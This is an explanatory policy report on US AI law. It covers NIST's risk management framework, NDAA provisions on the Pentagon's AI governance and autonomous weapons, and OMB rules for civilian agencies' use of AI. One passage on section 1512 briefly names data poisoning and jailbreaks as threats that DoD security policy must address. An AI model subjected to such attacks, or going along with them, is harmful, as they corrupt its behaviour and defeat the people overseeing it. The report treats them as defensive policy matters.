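Section 5301 requires NIST's director to "work to develop" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI within two years, and to update it periodically. The framework must provide standards, guidelines and procedures for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks. It must also define the aspects of trustworthiness that apply across all sectors, and the law lists twelve, including explainability, safety, privacy, robustness, fairness and bias.

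The law requires NIST to develop the framework in collaboration with public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Section 5302 also requires it to seek advice from universities, companies, civil society groups, state, Tribal and local governments, and experts in social science, ethics and law. NIST must also let the public comment, "as appropriate".

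Section 5301 does not require anyone to use the framework, and it gives NIST no power to inspect or fine companies that ignore it. This probably made the section easy to pass. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have bound companies, stalled in the same Congress.

The section didn't provide any money either. Ten days after enactment, Tiedrich and colleagues, lawyers at a large firm, wrote that Congress had "appropriated $400 million to NIST through FY 2025". The law only authorizes appropriations, rising from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. Since lawyers made this mistake, other readers probably have too.

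### From a request for information to version 1.0

NIST began by asking the public for information in July 2021. It published a concept paper that December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and held three workshops before releasing version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, its main page on the subject, the process was "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative", and the comments on the drafts are public.

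NIST released the framework 25 days after January 1, 2023, which was two years from enactment. That is prompt by the standards of congressional deadlines, and it may not have been late at all, because the law gave the director two years to "work to develop" a framework and did not strictly say when to finish it.

NIST might well have written an AI risk framework without the NDAA. It had already produced a voluntary cybersecurity framework under a 2013 executive order, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* described the new AI duties in 2021 as an expansion of work NIST already had under way on bias, explainability and standards. The statute added a deadline and a list of required contents. It also gave the project a legal basis that a new president could not remove, and one took office 19 days after enactment.

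### The four functions, applied to one system

The framework sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and breaks these into 72 more specific outcomes. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads patients' messages and moves the urgent ones to the top of a nurse's list.

Under the govern function, the hospital decides who approves the software and who can switch it off, works out which privacy laws apply, and gives nurses a way to report mistakes. These arrangements cover all of the hospital's AI systems and should be in place before it buys this one.

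To map the risks, staff write down what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. They note that overlooking a message about chest pain is much worse than a false alarm, and that some patients write in Spanish although the supplier developed the software mainly with English text. After this step, the hospital should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the software.

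Measuring means testing the software, for example by running it on 1,000 of the hospital's old messages. Suppose it misses 8 of the 100 that nurses had judged urgent. Even if an overall miss rate of 8 percent looks tolerable, the rate may differ between groups. If 80 of the urgent messages were in English and 20 in Spanish, and the software missed four in each language, it missed 5 percent of the English ones and 20 percent of the Spanish ones.

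The hospital then has to manage what it found. It could send all Spanish messages straight to a nurse until the supplier fixes the problem, repeat the test every few months, and set a miss rate at which it will turn the software off.

The framework does not specify what that rate should be. Each organization chooses how much risk to accept, so two hospitals could follow the framework conscientiously and make opposite decisions about the same product. This flexibility lets one document cover a chatbot, a loan model and a medical device, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that an organization has not followed the framework. The original bill would have required NIST to include implementation steps, which might have narrowed the range of choices a little. Congress dropped that requirement, but NIST published a companion "playbook" of suggestions anyway.

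### How a voluntary document acquired force

OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still lists the framework as non-binding. Other institutions have given it some force by referring to it in binding documents.

A section of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 18937*, requires NIST's director to carry out the Initiative Act's activities and to expand the agency's scientific staff and research infrastructure for AI. The section binds only NIST. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then directed NIST to supplement the framework with a companion document on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST released it in July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the document is still available on NIST's page.

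Federal agencies have another reason to use the framework, because it gives them a way to meet the binding rules that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for their use of AI. Slides by NIST's Schlenoff describe plans for more guidance on using the framework to implement OMB's rules.

NIST is also adding AI to Special Publication 800-53, the catalog of security controls that agencies already have to apply to their computer systems. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*, NIST researcher Martin Stanley discusses new "overlays" that adapt those controls to AI. Agency security staff may pay more attention to these overlays than to a separate voluntary framework, because they already have to use the catalog.

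States have used the framework differently, by rewarding companies that follow it. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required organizations using AI for important decisions about people to run a risk management program. It named the latest version of NIST's framework as one standard for judging whether the program was reasonable. A company that found and fixed its own violation could also cite compliance with the framework in its defense. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before anyone had to comply, so it offers little evidence of how these rewards affect companies.

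The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a narrower provision for companies that discover a violation through their own internal review. They have a defense if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's generative AI companion or another recognized framework. The act does not require companies to follow NIST's guidance.

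Private contracts can also make the framework binding, without legislation. If a hospital's purchase agreement requires the supplier to follow the framework and the supplier does not, the hospital can sue for breach of contract. Proving the failure is still difficult unless the contract specifies which tests the supplier must run and what results are acceptable.

### Does it change practice?

Organizations that endorse or refer to the framework are easier to find than evidence that it changes what they do. NIST keeps a page of examples from organizations that use it, and publishes translations and "crosswalks" that match its parts to other standards. Schlenoff's slides quote IBM urging the White House in 2025 to keep using the framework to influence AI policy among US allies. IBM's support shows that at least one large company finds the framework useful or preferable to the alternatives,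 but not that the company has changed how it builds anything.

Matching a company's rules to the framework on paper also takes little effort. In November 2026, Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* compared a privately written set of AI controls with all 72 of the framework's outcomes and found that the controls met 47 directly and 25 in part. Saxton drafted the comparison with the help of an AI tool one day and reviewed it the next. Such a comparison may help someone choose controls, but it doesn't show a customer or a regulator whether anyone carries them out. Better evidence would come from comparing how often organizations that adopted the framework, and similar ones that did not, delayed, altered or dropped a system after testing it. The examples NIST has collected cannot provide that evidence, because organizations with nothing to show have little reason to submit one.

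### The order to revise it

In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (text reproduced in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Cybersecurity Dive called this a nod to right-wing criticism of AI safety work. The plan set no deadline for the revision and did not ask for changes to the framework's four functions.

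Section 5301 limits how far such a revision can go. The president can tell NIST to update the framework, since the statute calls for periodic updates. The statute does not mention misinformation, diversity programs or climate change, so NIST could delete the framework's passage on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion and still comply with the law. But Congress listed fairness and bias among the terms the framework must define, and separately told NIST to support standards for testing bias. Removing them would depart from the statute, although it is unclear who could sue NIST over that.

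NIST has not finished the revision. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the Action Plan, alongside evaluating Chinese models and writing standards for high-security data centers. A notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) cites the plan and says a revised version is in progress. NIST still offers version 1.0 for download.

In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a version of the AI Risk Management Framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. In July, it announced a program that will grade AI models on data reserved for that purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). More than 400 people attended a workshop in May on handling AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.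 NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NIST's model-testing unit, formerly CAISI, appears as CAISSI in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The Action Plan prompted both the incident report and the revision. Section 5301 still requires NIST to maintain a framework, but the White House has considerable influence over what NIST works on first and how it words the result. Those choices also affect states whose laws refer to the "latest version" of the framework. When NIST publishes its revision, the document that a Texas company can cite in its defense may change without a vote by the Texas legislature or Congress.

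## How have defense bills shaped the Pentagon's own use of AI?

NIST's framework came from a civilian bill passed as part of the NDAA, but most AI provisions in the NDAA are instructions to DoD itself. The armed services committees oversee the department and can give it new instructions every year. Since 2018 they have tried to settle who is in charge of AI there, demanded notice of what the department does with autonomous weapons, and ordered standards for the models it uses. Through FY2026 they set few limits on what the military may do with AI. Several senators proposed such limits in 2026, after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's FY2027 bill contains some of them.

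### Who runs AI in the department

Section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA, which became law in August 2018, required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's efforts to develop AI and move it into operational use, and to make one senior official responsible. DoD had already set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by internal memo less than two months earlier. The statute mostly added a legal duty to do what the department already wanted to do.

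The most influential part of section 238 has been its definition of AI, which has five overlapping parts. A system counts as AI if it fits any of them. One part covers any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, which includes both spam filters and missiles that pick their own targets. Congress wrote this definition for section 238 alone and told the Secretary to produce another for the department's use. Later laws and White House rules for civilian agencies borrowed the section 238 definition anyway, although the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act has a shorter one. This breadth does little harm in a law about coordination, but it matters more when a later law attaches duties to everything the definition covers.

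Congress then tried to strengthen the center. The FY2021 NDAA let the center's director sign new contracts worth up to $75 million a year through fiscal 2025, so that it would depend less on other offices for purchasing. The act also had the director report to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the center in 2022 along with the department's digital service and data office.

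Congress neither requested nor blocked this merger. The FY2026 NDAA assigns several of its new AI duties to the head of the merged office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The center that Congress strengthened lasted about four years, but section 238's coordination duty and definition are still in use, and members continue to build on the section. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would restate the coordination duty, with the CDAO in charge, and add a duty to prepare DoD for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

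### Three rounds of questions about autonomous weapons

DoD's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. DoD published the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses force, but a person does not have to control the weapon by hand. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a human might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

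Suppose the Navy wants a small unmanned boat that can find and attack enemy boats without an operator choosing each one. Before formal development begins, three officials have to approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the Navy can use the boat in operations, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition have to approve it. If the need is urgent, one of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirements.

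None of this originally involved Congress. Three successive NDAAs changed that by requiring DoD to report different things to the congressional defense committees.

| NDAA | What sets off the duty | What the committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | DoD changes the directive | A briefing on the change and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| FY2025 | DoD approves or deploys lethal autonomous weapons | A report that also covers systems with waivers | Every year through 2029 |
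| FY2026, section 1061 | DoD waives the directive | An unclassified written notice with the reasons, the system and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

If DoD had waived the review for the Navy's boat in early 2024, these provisions would not have required it to tell the committees, because the directive itself had not changed. Under the FY2025 law, the boat would appear in an annual report, perhaps many months after sailors began using it. Under section 1061, the committees should learn of the waiver within 30 days. DoD can put sensitive details in a classified annex but cannot classify the whole notice.

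Section 1061 does not require a second notice if DoD expects a waiver to last six months and then extends it for three years. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date. They also warn that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports. None of the three laws lets Congress block a change, an approval or a waiver, so the committees would have to use their ordinary powers, such as hearings, funding or another provision in the next NDAA.

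### Why Congress asked for information and did not write the rule

DoD had already written the directive when Congress took up the subject. To require notice of changes, approvals and waivers, members only had to agree that they wanted to know about them. Members who think the United States needs autonomous weapons to compete with China could vote for that along with members who want to ban them. They would have had to settle their disagreement to write a rule on the weapons into statute.

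It would also have forced them to define the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to both armed services committees, that DoD has never defined the phrase and can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. But a definition is hard to write. Requiring a person to approve each shot might rule out defenses against incoming missiles that leave no time for approval, while accepting a commander's general decision to switch a system on might add little to current practice.

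Statutes are also harder to correct than directives. If Congress writes all or part of the directive into law, Basumallik and colleagues suggest it could let DoD waive some requirements for good reason, or set a sunset after one or two years so that members have to revisit the rule. Either would weaken the protection that ARI wants from a statute, though with a short sunset Congress would at least have to vote to keep the rule.

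ARI had worried that the directive could be revised. On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The FY2024 law entitles the committees to an explanation of any changes Hegseth makes, but not to a draft or a chance to object before the changes take effect.

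Asking questions can still lead to legislation later. Basumallik and colleagues see the three notice duties as a good example of Congress building on its own work as an issue becomes more important. That describes the sequence fairly, but it is less clear that what DoD reported persuaded anyone to go further. The proposals for binding rules came in the months after the Anthropic dispute, and during or just after a war in which the military used AI to plan strikes, and members could have read about both in the news.

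### Nuclear weapons

Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA states a policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy also covers the checks that confirm whether an order is genuine.

Few officials disagreed with Congress's position. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, a month before the NDAA became law, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Putting this existing position on record made it more awkward for a later administration to abandon, but Congress's "should not" is weaker than a ban. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck had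 sought a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Security rules and model assessments

The FY2026 NDAA deals more with the AI models DoD uses for purposes other than weapons than with weapons themselves. Section 1512, one of two sections on security, requires a policy for the cybersecurity and governance of all the department's AI and machine-learning systems. The policy must address threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), DoD is to build this policy into its existing cybersecurity frameworks.

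Section 1513 extends the idea to contractors. DoD must work with industry and universities on a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI systems, covering risks such as insider threats and tampering by adversaries. It must then amend its contracting rules, or take similar action, to apply the resulting practices to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. Congress also told DoD to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development, but did not specify how much weight to give each. An official who cares mostly about speed could therefore comply with a short list of requirements.

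Section 1533 is broader. It creates the team that has until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The CDAO leads the team, which also includes chief information officers, the services' acquisition executives and the chief AI officers of the combatant commands. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models that DoD might buy and set up a process for reviewing and approving their proposed uses. By January 1, 2027, DoD must name officials to lead this work in particular fields. The text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* already puts the CDAO in charge of one field, business systems, and has it provide guidance on commercial models for the whole department.

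Much of this depends on two terms that the law does not define. The team must create "governance structures" and set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk". It could read the second phrase as an order to test a targeting tool far more thoroughly than a scheduling assistant, or it could only sort systems into high, medium and low risk.

Congress defined the "major" systems that DoD must assess by January 2028, using a threshold of 500 users a year. The threshold is easy to apply, but it depends only on the number of users, not on what the system does. Suppose 20,000 employees use a chatbot to fill in travel claims, while 300 analysts use another model to recommend targets. The law would require DoD to assess only the chatbot, though DoD could choose to assess both. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask DoD how it will judge the safety and ethics of systems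 below the threshold, and of those still in research or testing.

They also doubt that the schedule suits the technology, since companies release new frontier models many times a year. By January 2028, DoD may well have replaced many of the models it was using when Congress passed the law. An assessment framework could still be useful then if it tests whatever model is in service, but it would be less useful if the team designs it around the systems of 2026.

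Section 1534 promotes wider use of AI by setting up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Congress wanted these to serve beginners as well as experts. The task force ends in January 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025). Basumallik and colleagues praise the attention to training but point out that the law deals less directly with how a successful experiment moves from the sandbox into use.

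The AGI committee in section 1535 also started as a standalone bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on July 31, 2025. The bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 1, 2026. The NDAA kept the deadline but renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and the military services' second-ranking officers are members, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The committee must forecast the technology and consider how commanders will keep oversight of AI and whether people will be able to override it.

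An earlier version of the NDAA defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", Kraus notes. The final law contains no definition, but the committee can adopt one, and its choice will affect its advice. If AGI means a system that can do most office work, DoD may need a plan almost immediately. With a stricter definition, the committee could put off the whole subject.

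### Did DoD meet the 2026 deadlines?

Several of these duties came due in 2026.

| Date | What DoD had to do | Section | Whom it had to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | 1535 | Nobody |
| April 1 | Set up the sandbox task force | 1534 | The defense committees, by August 1 |
| June 1 | Set up the model assessment team | 1533 | The defense committees, within 30 days |
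| June 16 | Report progress on security requirements for AI procurement | 1513 | The defense committees |
| August 1 | Brief Congress on the task force's goals | 1534 | The defense committees |

As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that DoD had set up the steering committee or that the committee had met. They did not treat this as proof of a missed deadline, because DoD does not have to announce either step. For the other items, DoD must inform the congressional committees, but it usually does so privately. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether DoD met a deadline unless a member of Congress talks about it.

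In March, before the deadline for setting up the steering committee, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on DoD's plans for it. Banks wanted the committee to pay attention to competition with China. The letter had no legal force, but it showed the department that at least one senator would notice if the committee did nothing.

### Lasting oversight or box-checking?

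ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that section 1533 will set "crucial precedents" and that the assessment team's work will provide "essential institutional guardrails". ARI is partly judging its own work, since it takes credit for helping the section survive the final negotiations. But there are good reasons to expect this oversight to last. A new defense secretary can quickly cancel a predecessor's memo but needs Congress to cancel a statutory duty. The assessment team runs until the end of 2030, nearly two years into the next presidential term. It also has to brief the committees within 30 days of major milestones, which gives congressional staff regular chances to ask difficult questions. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) expected the FY2026 law to affect AI in warfare and intelligence for decades.

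Basumallik and colleagues think the provisions could also turn into a box-checking exercise, and give the steering committee as an example. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and have no dedicated staff for the work, so they may send subordinates, who have less authority to settle arguments between the services. If the committee meets only as often as the law requires, it will have met three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. The subordinates could write a report that covers every topic Congress listed and leave the hard disagreements for later, but the committee has nothing further to deliver in its remaining 11 months.

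This outcome is not inevitable, since DoD has used similar committees to get things done on software modernization and autonomous systems. Much depends on whether the leaders put their own time into the work and whether members of Congress keep asking about it. By mid-2026 it was too early to say which view was right. An on-time report in January would be weak evidence, because even an idle committee could produce one. It would be stronger evidence if the assessment framework led DoD to delay or reject a model that commanders wanted.

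### The January 2026 strategy and the Anthropic dispute

Three weeks after the FY2026 NDAA became law, Hegseth gave the department very different priorities. In an AI strategy memo dated January 9, he wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The strategy calls for weighing risks as if the country were at war and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows down AI.

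The board cannot repeal section 1533, but the people who must carry it out work for the person who wrote the strategy, and the law's open terms leave them plenty of room to interpret it. Kraus expects that the assessment framework may focus less on safety than the text suggests. The CDAO is in an especially difficult position, having to lead both the team that checks AI models and the task force that promotes their use.

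The security provisions fit the strategy better. Hegseth has included secure use in the department's definition of "responsible AI", and no military wants an adversary to steal or corrupt its models. The department is therefore probably more likely to implement sections 1512 and 1513 energetically than the parts of section 1533 about ethics. But section 1513's instruction to weigh security against speed gives officials a reason to keep the requirements light.

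The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head in February. According to a short account in the conservative outlet Townhall (2026), the company refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its systems. Anthropic argued that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and worried about mass surveillance if the government removed the company's safeguards. The Pentagon's chief technology officer clashed with the company over this.

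The law prohibits little, so "all lawful use" is a broad permission. No NDAA had banned fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which featured prominently in the dispute, allows them after review and can itself be waived. The limits Anthropic wanted would have come from a contract, which binds only its parties, so the Pentagon could look for another supplier. Several members of Congress took roughly the position that somebody should set limits on the military, but not a company.

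NSPM-11 added to the pressure for speed in June. Besides the update to the directive, it gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to review their procurement processes so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The assessment team's guidelines for buying models are due much later. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether or how DoD would coordinate the two.

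### The bills that followed

Members introduced several standalone bills. The March 2026 *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* from Senator Slotkin's office describes a ban on three uses of AI by DoD, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, require detailed records of how the military selected targets, and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill to bar DoD from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct domestic surveillance of Americans, and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons. Gillibrand said the aim was "not to stifle technological progress", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use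 of AI*.

These bills had little chance of passing separately, but by introducing them just before the NDAA markups, their sponsors could hope to get the text into the NDAA. Just Security counted five senators with strong national security credentials who introduced military AI bills in May and June, and judged it increasingly likely that the NDAA would include substantive rules. The most successful bill was one of the last, introduced on June 8 by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the defense appropriations subcommittee and the Armed Services Committee, respectively. By the time the Armed Services Committee finished its markup on June 10, its Republican majority had accepted most of the Coons–Reed text into the base bill, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, the Arms Control Association reported.

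The Senate committee's text would put the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add specific requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe way to return to manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Designers and users would also have to enable commanders and operators to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Kelly with adding a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

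The text would also write the directive's review process into law, add testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which goes well beyond the FY2025 policy statement. It does not include Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

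The committee wanted to restrict autonomous weapons without discouraging them. Its bill urges DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology and would create a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Republicans probably accepted the restrictions partly because the bill gives the military a clearer legal basis for weapons it wants to build.

The House Armed Services Committee's approach leaves much more to DoD. Its *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft, includes sections on a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, a framework for deploying models rapidly, and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. DoD would have a year after enactment to update the policy, compared with 90 days under NSPM-11. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force. This could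 help after an accident, when everyone involved may have an interest in blaming the software. But DoD would write the procedures and could later revise them, as long as they still met these requirements.

ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, said in a statement that a May draft of the NDAA did not do enough to speed up beneficial uses of AI and should contain more safeguards. In its June letter, ARI asked Congress to require meaningful human oversight of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force.

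Both chambers' proposals could apply to more than weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that during the war in Iran, DoD made heavy use of AI systems that help people plan strikes. He read the proposals as requiring some governance of those systems too. Planners now ask AI which targets to attack and with what, and then have it work out the steps. A human may approve the resulting plan but have had little influence on it. Rules about who can switch off a weapon do little to address that problem, but records of how a system selected its targets might help.

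The Senate's more detailed text also has weaknesses. It does not directly address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether DoD could still skip the review in an emergency. If it could, the notice duty in section 1061 would remain important. If it could not, commanders would lose a flexibility they have had for years, and DoD would have a strong reason to lobby against the Senate text. The text also relies on DoD's operational testing office to ensure that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so appropriators would have to fund the extra work.

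*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) presents both versions of the bill as part of a wider effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. If so, the House and Senate committees disagree mainly about how firmly to check that power. Negotiators could take the Senate's rules, the House's order to update the policy, or a mixture, such as the nuclear ban with a longer deadline for the rest. Incident reporting has a better chance of reaching the final bill because both committees proposed a version of it.

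Congress had not passed a final FY2027 bill by early December. Until one becomes law, the requirement for human judgment in autonomous weapons rests on a directive that DoD can change.

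## How did riders come to govern AI in civilian agencies, and did the agencies comply?

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and the House Oversight Committee oversee how civilian agencies are run. Unlike the armed services committees, they have no annual bill of their own, and their two main AI measures became law as parts of larger bills. Both measures require OMB, the White House budget office, to instruct the agencies. OMB issued its main instructions two and a half years late. Civilian agencies now publish much more about their AI than they did in 2022, but they still leave out much of the safety information that OMB requires on the systems that matter most.

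### The two laws

The AI in Government Act began as a standalone bill, H.R. 2575. In September 2020, Representative Carolyn Maloney brought it to the House floor under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for bills with little opposition, according to the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Congress enacted a version that December as part of the package that funded the government for fiscal 2021, though the act itself provides no funding.

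The *AI in Government Act of 2020*, as enacted, gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memorandum on buying and using AI. The memorandum had to recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil rights, identify best practices for finding and reducing bias, and supply a template for agency plans. Each agency then had 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

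Other sections set up a center at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help agencies adopt AI. They also required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to create or update a job category for AI specialists and forecast how many each agency would need. The section on the center expired in December 2025.

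U.S. Congress' *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), part of the FY2023 NDAA, directs OMB to require each agency to inventory its current and planned AI uses and to have agencies make the inventories public "to the extent practicable". President Trump's December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI had already required most civilian agencies to publish such inventories. The Act also covers independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the order had left out, but it exempts DoD and the intelligence agencies. An analyst quoted by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, thought Congress had found an earlier list of DoD's AI projects useful and wanted the same from other agencies.

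The rider was weaker than the standalone bill, S. 1353, which had reached the Senate's calendar. The bill would have required inventories every year for ten years, while the rider's requirement lasts five years, until early 2028. The bill would also have made agencies check the AI they were already using against OMB's guidance, which the rider's inventory section does not require.

A clause in the rider that later proved important directs OMB to make sure that AI contracts protect privacy and civil liberties, and to address "any other issue or concern" that OMB's director considers relevant to appropriate use. Congress did not limit what those concerns could be.

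### From the statute to one agency's software

OMB's memorandum was due in September 2021, but OMB did not publish a draft until November 2023. It received 208 comments and issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on March 28. By then President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had also called for the memorandum. The order required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, and the memorandum described the job. The memorandum also set minimum safety practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and required agencies to stop using systems that did not meet them.

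Neither statute mentions such an order to stop, and one commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to issue it. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's response to the comments, relied on both acts, including the "any other issue or concern" clause, and on OMB's older power to set policy for federal information technology. The AI in Government Act adds little to this argument, because it refers to informing policies, recommending approaches and identifying best practices. The argument depends mainly on the open-ended clause, which expires in December 2027, and on the older power.

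On other points, the statutes left OMB no choice. Some commenters wanted agencies to keep their compliance plans private because attackers might exploit them. OMB replied that the AI in Government Act requires agencies to publish the plans, so the memorandum had to require publication too.

Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls documents like these "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into structures and procedures that agencies can act on. The president's staff writes most of their content. Two administrations issued different rules under the same few paragraphs from Congress.

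Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 did not address what agencies had already done under it. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced the 2024 memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which notes that the AI in Government Act required OMB to issue it. The new memorandum puts more emphasis on speed and on buying American AI, but it keeps the Chief AI Officers, compliance plans and inventories. OMB also replaced its guidance on buying AI. MeriTalk, a trade publication, judged that the two new memoranda had largely the same goals as the two they replaced.

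The biggest change for safety was to the criteria for which systems need extra care. The 2025 memorandum replaced the 2024 memorandum's two overlapping categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with a single category, "high-impact" (JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). The test for the new category is also narrower.

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that reads disability claims and recommends approving or denying each one. If the recommendation will be the principal basis for the decision, the software is high-impact. The agency has to test it before use, assess its likely effects, train staff to oversee it and let claimants appeal. If the software can't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it. The agency can waive a requirement, but it has to report the waiver publicly, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised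 Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The agency lists this software in its inventory and describes how it handles all its AI in its compliance plan.

According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, pilots of limited scale and duration can be exempt from some of these requirements if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still applies the safety practices where practicable.

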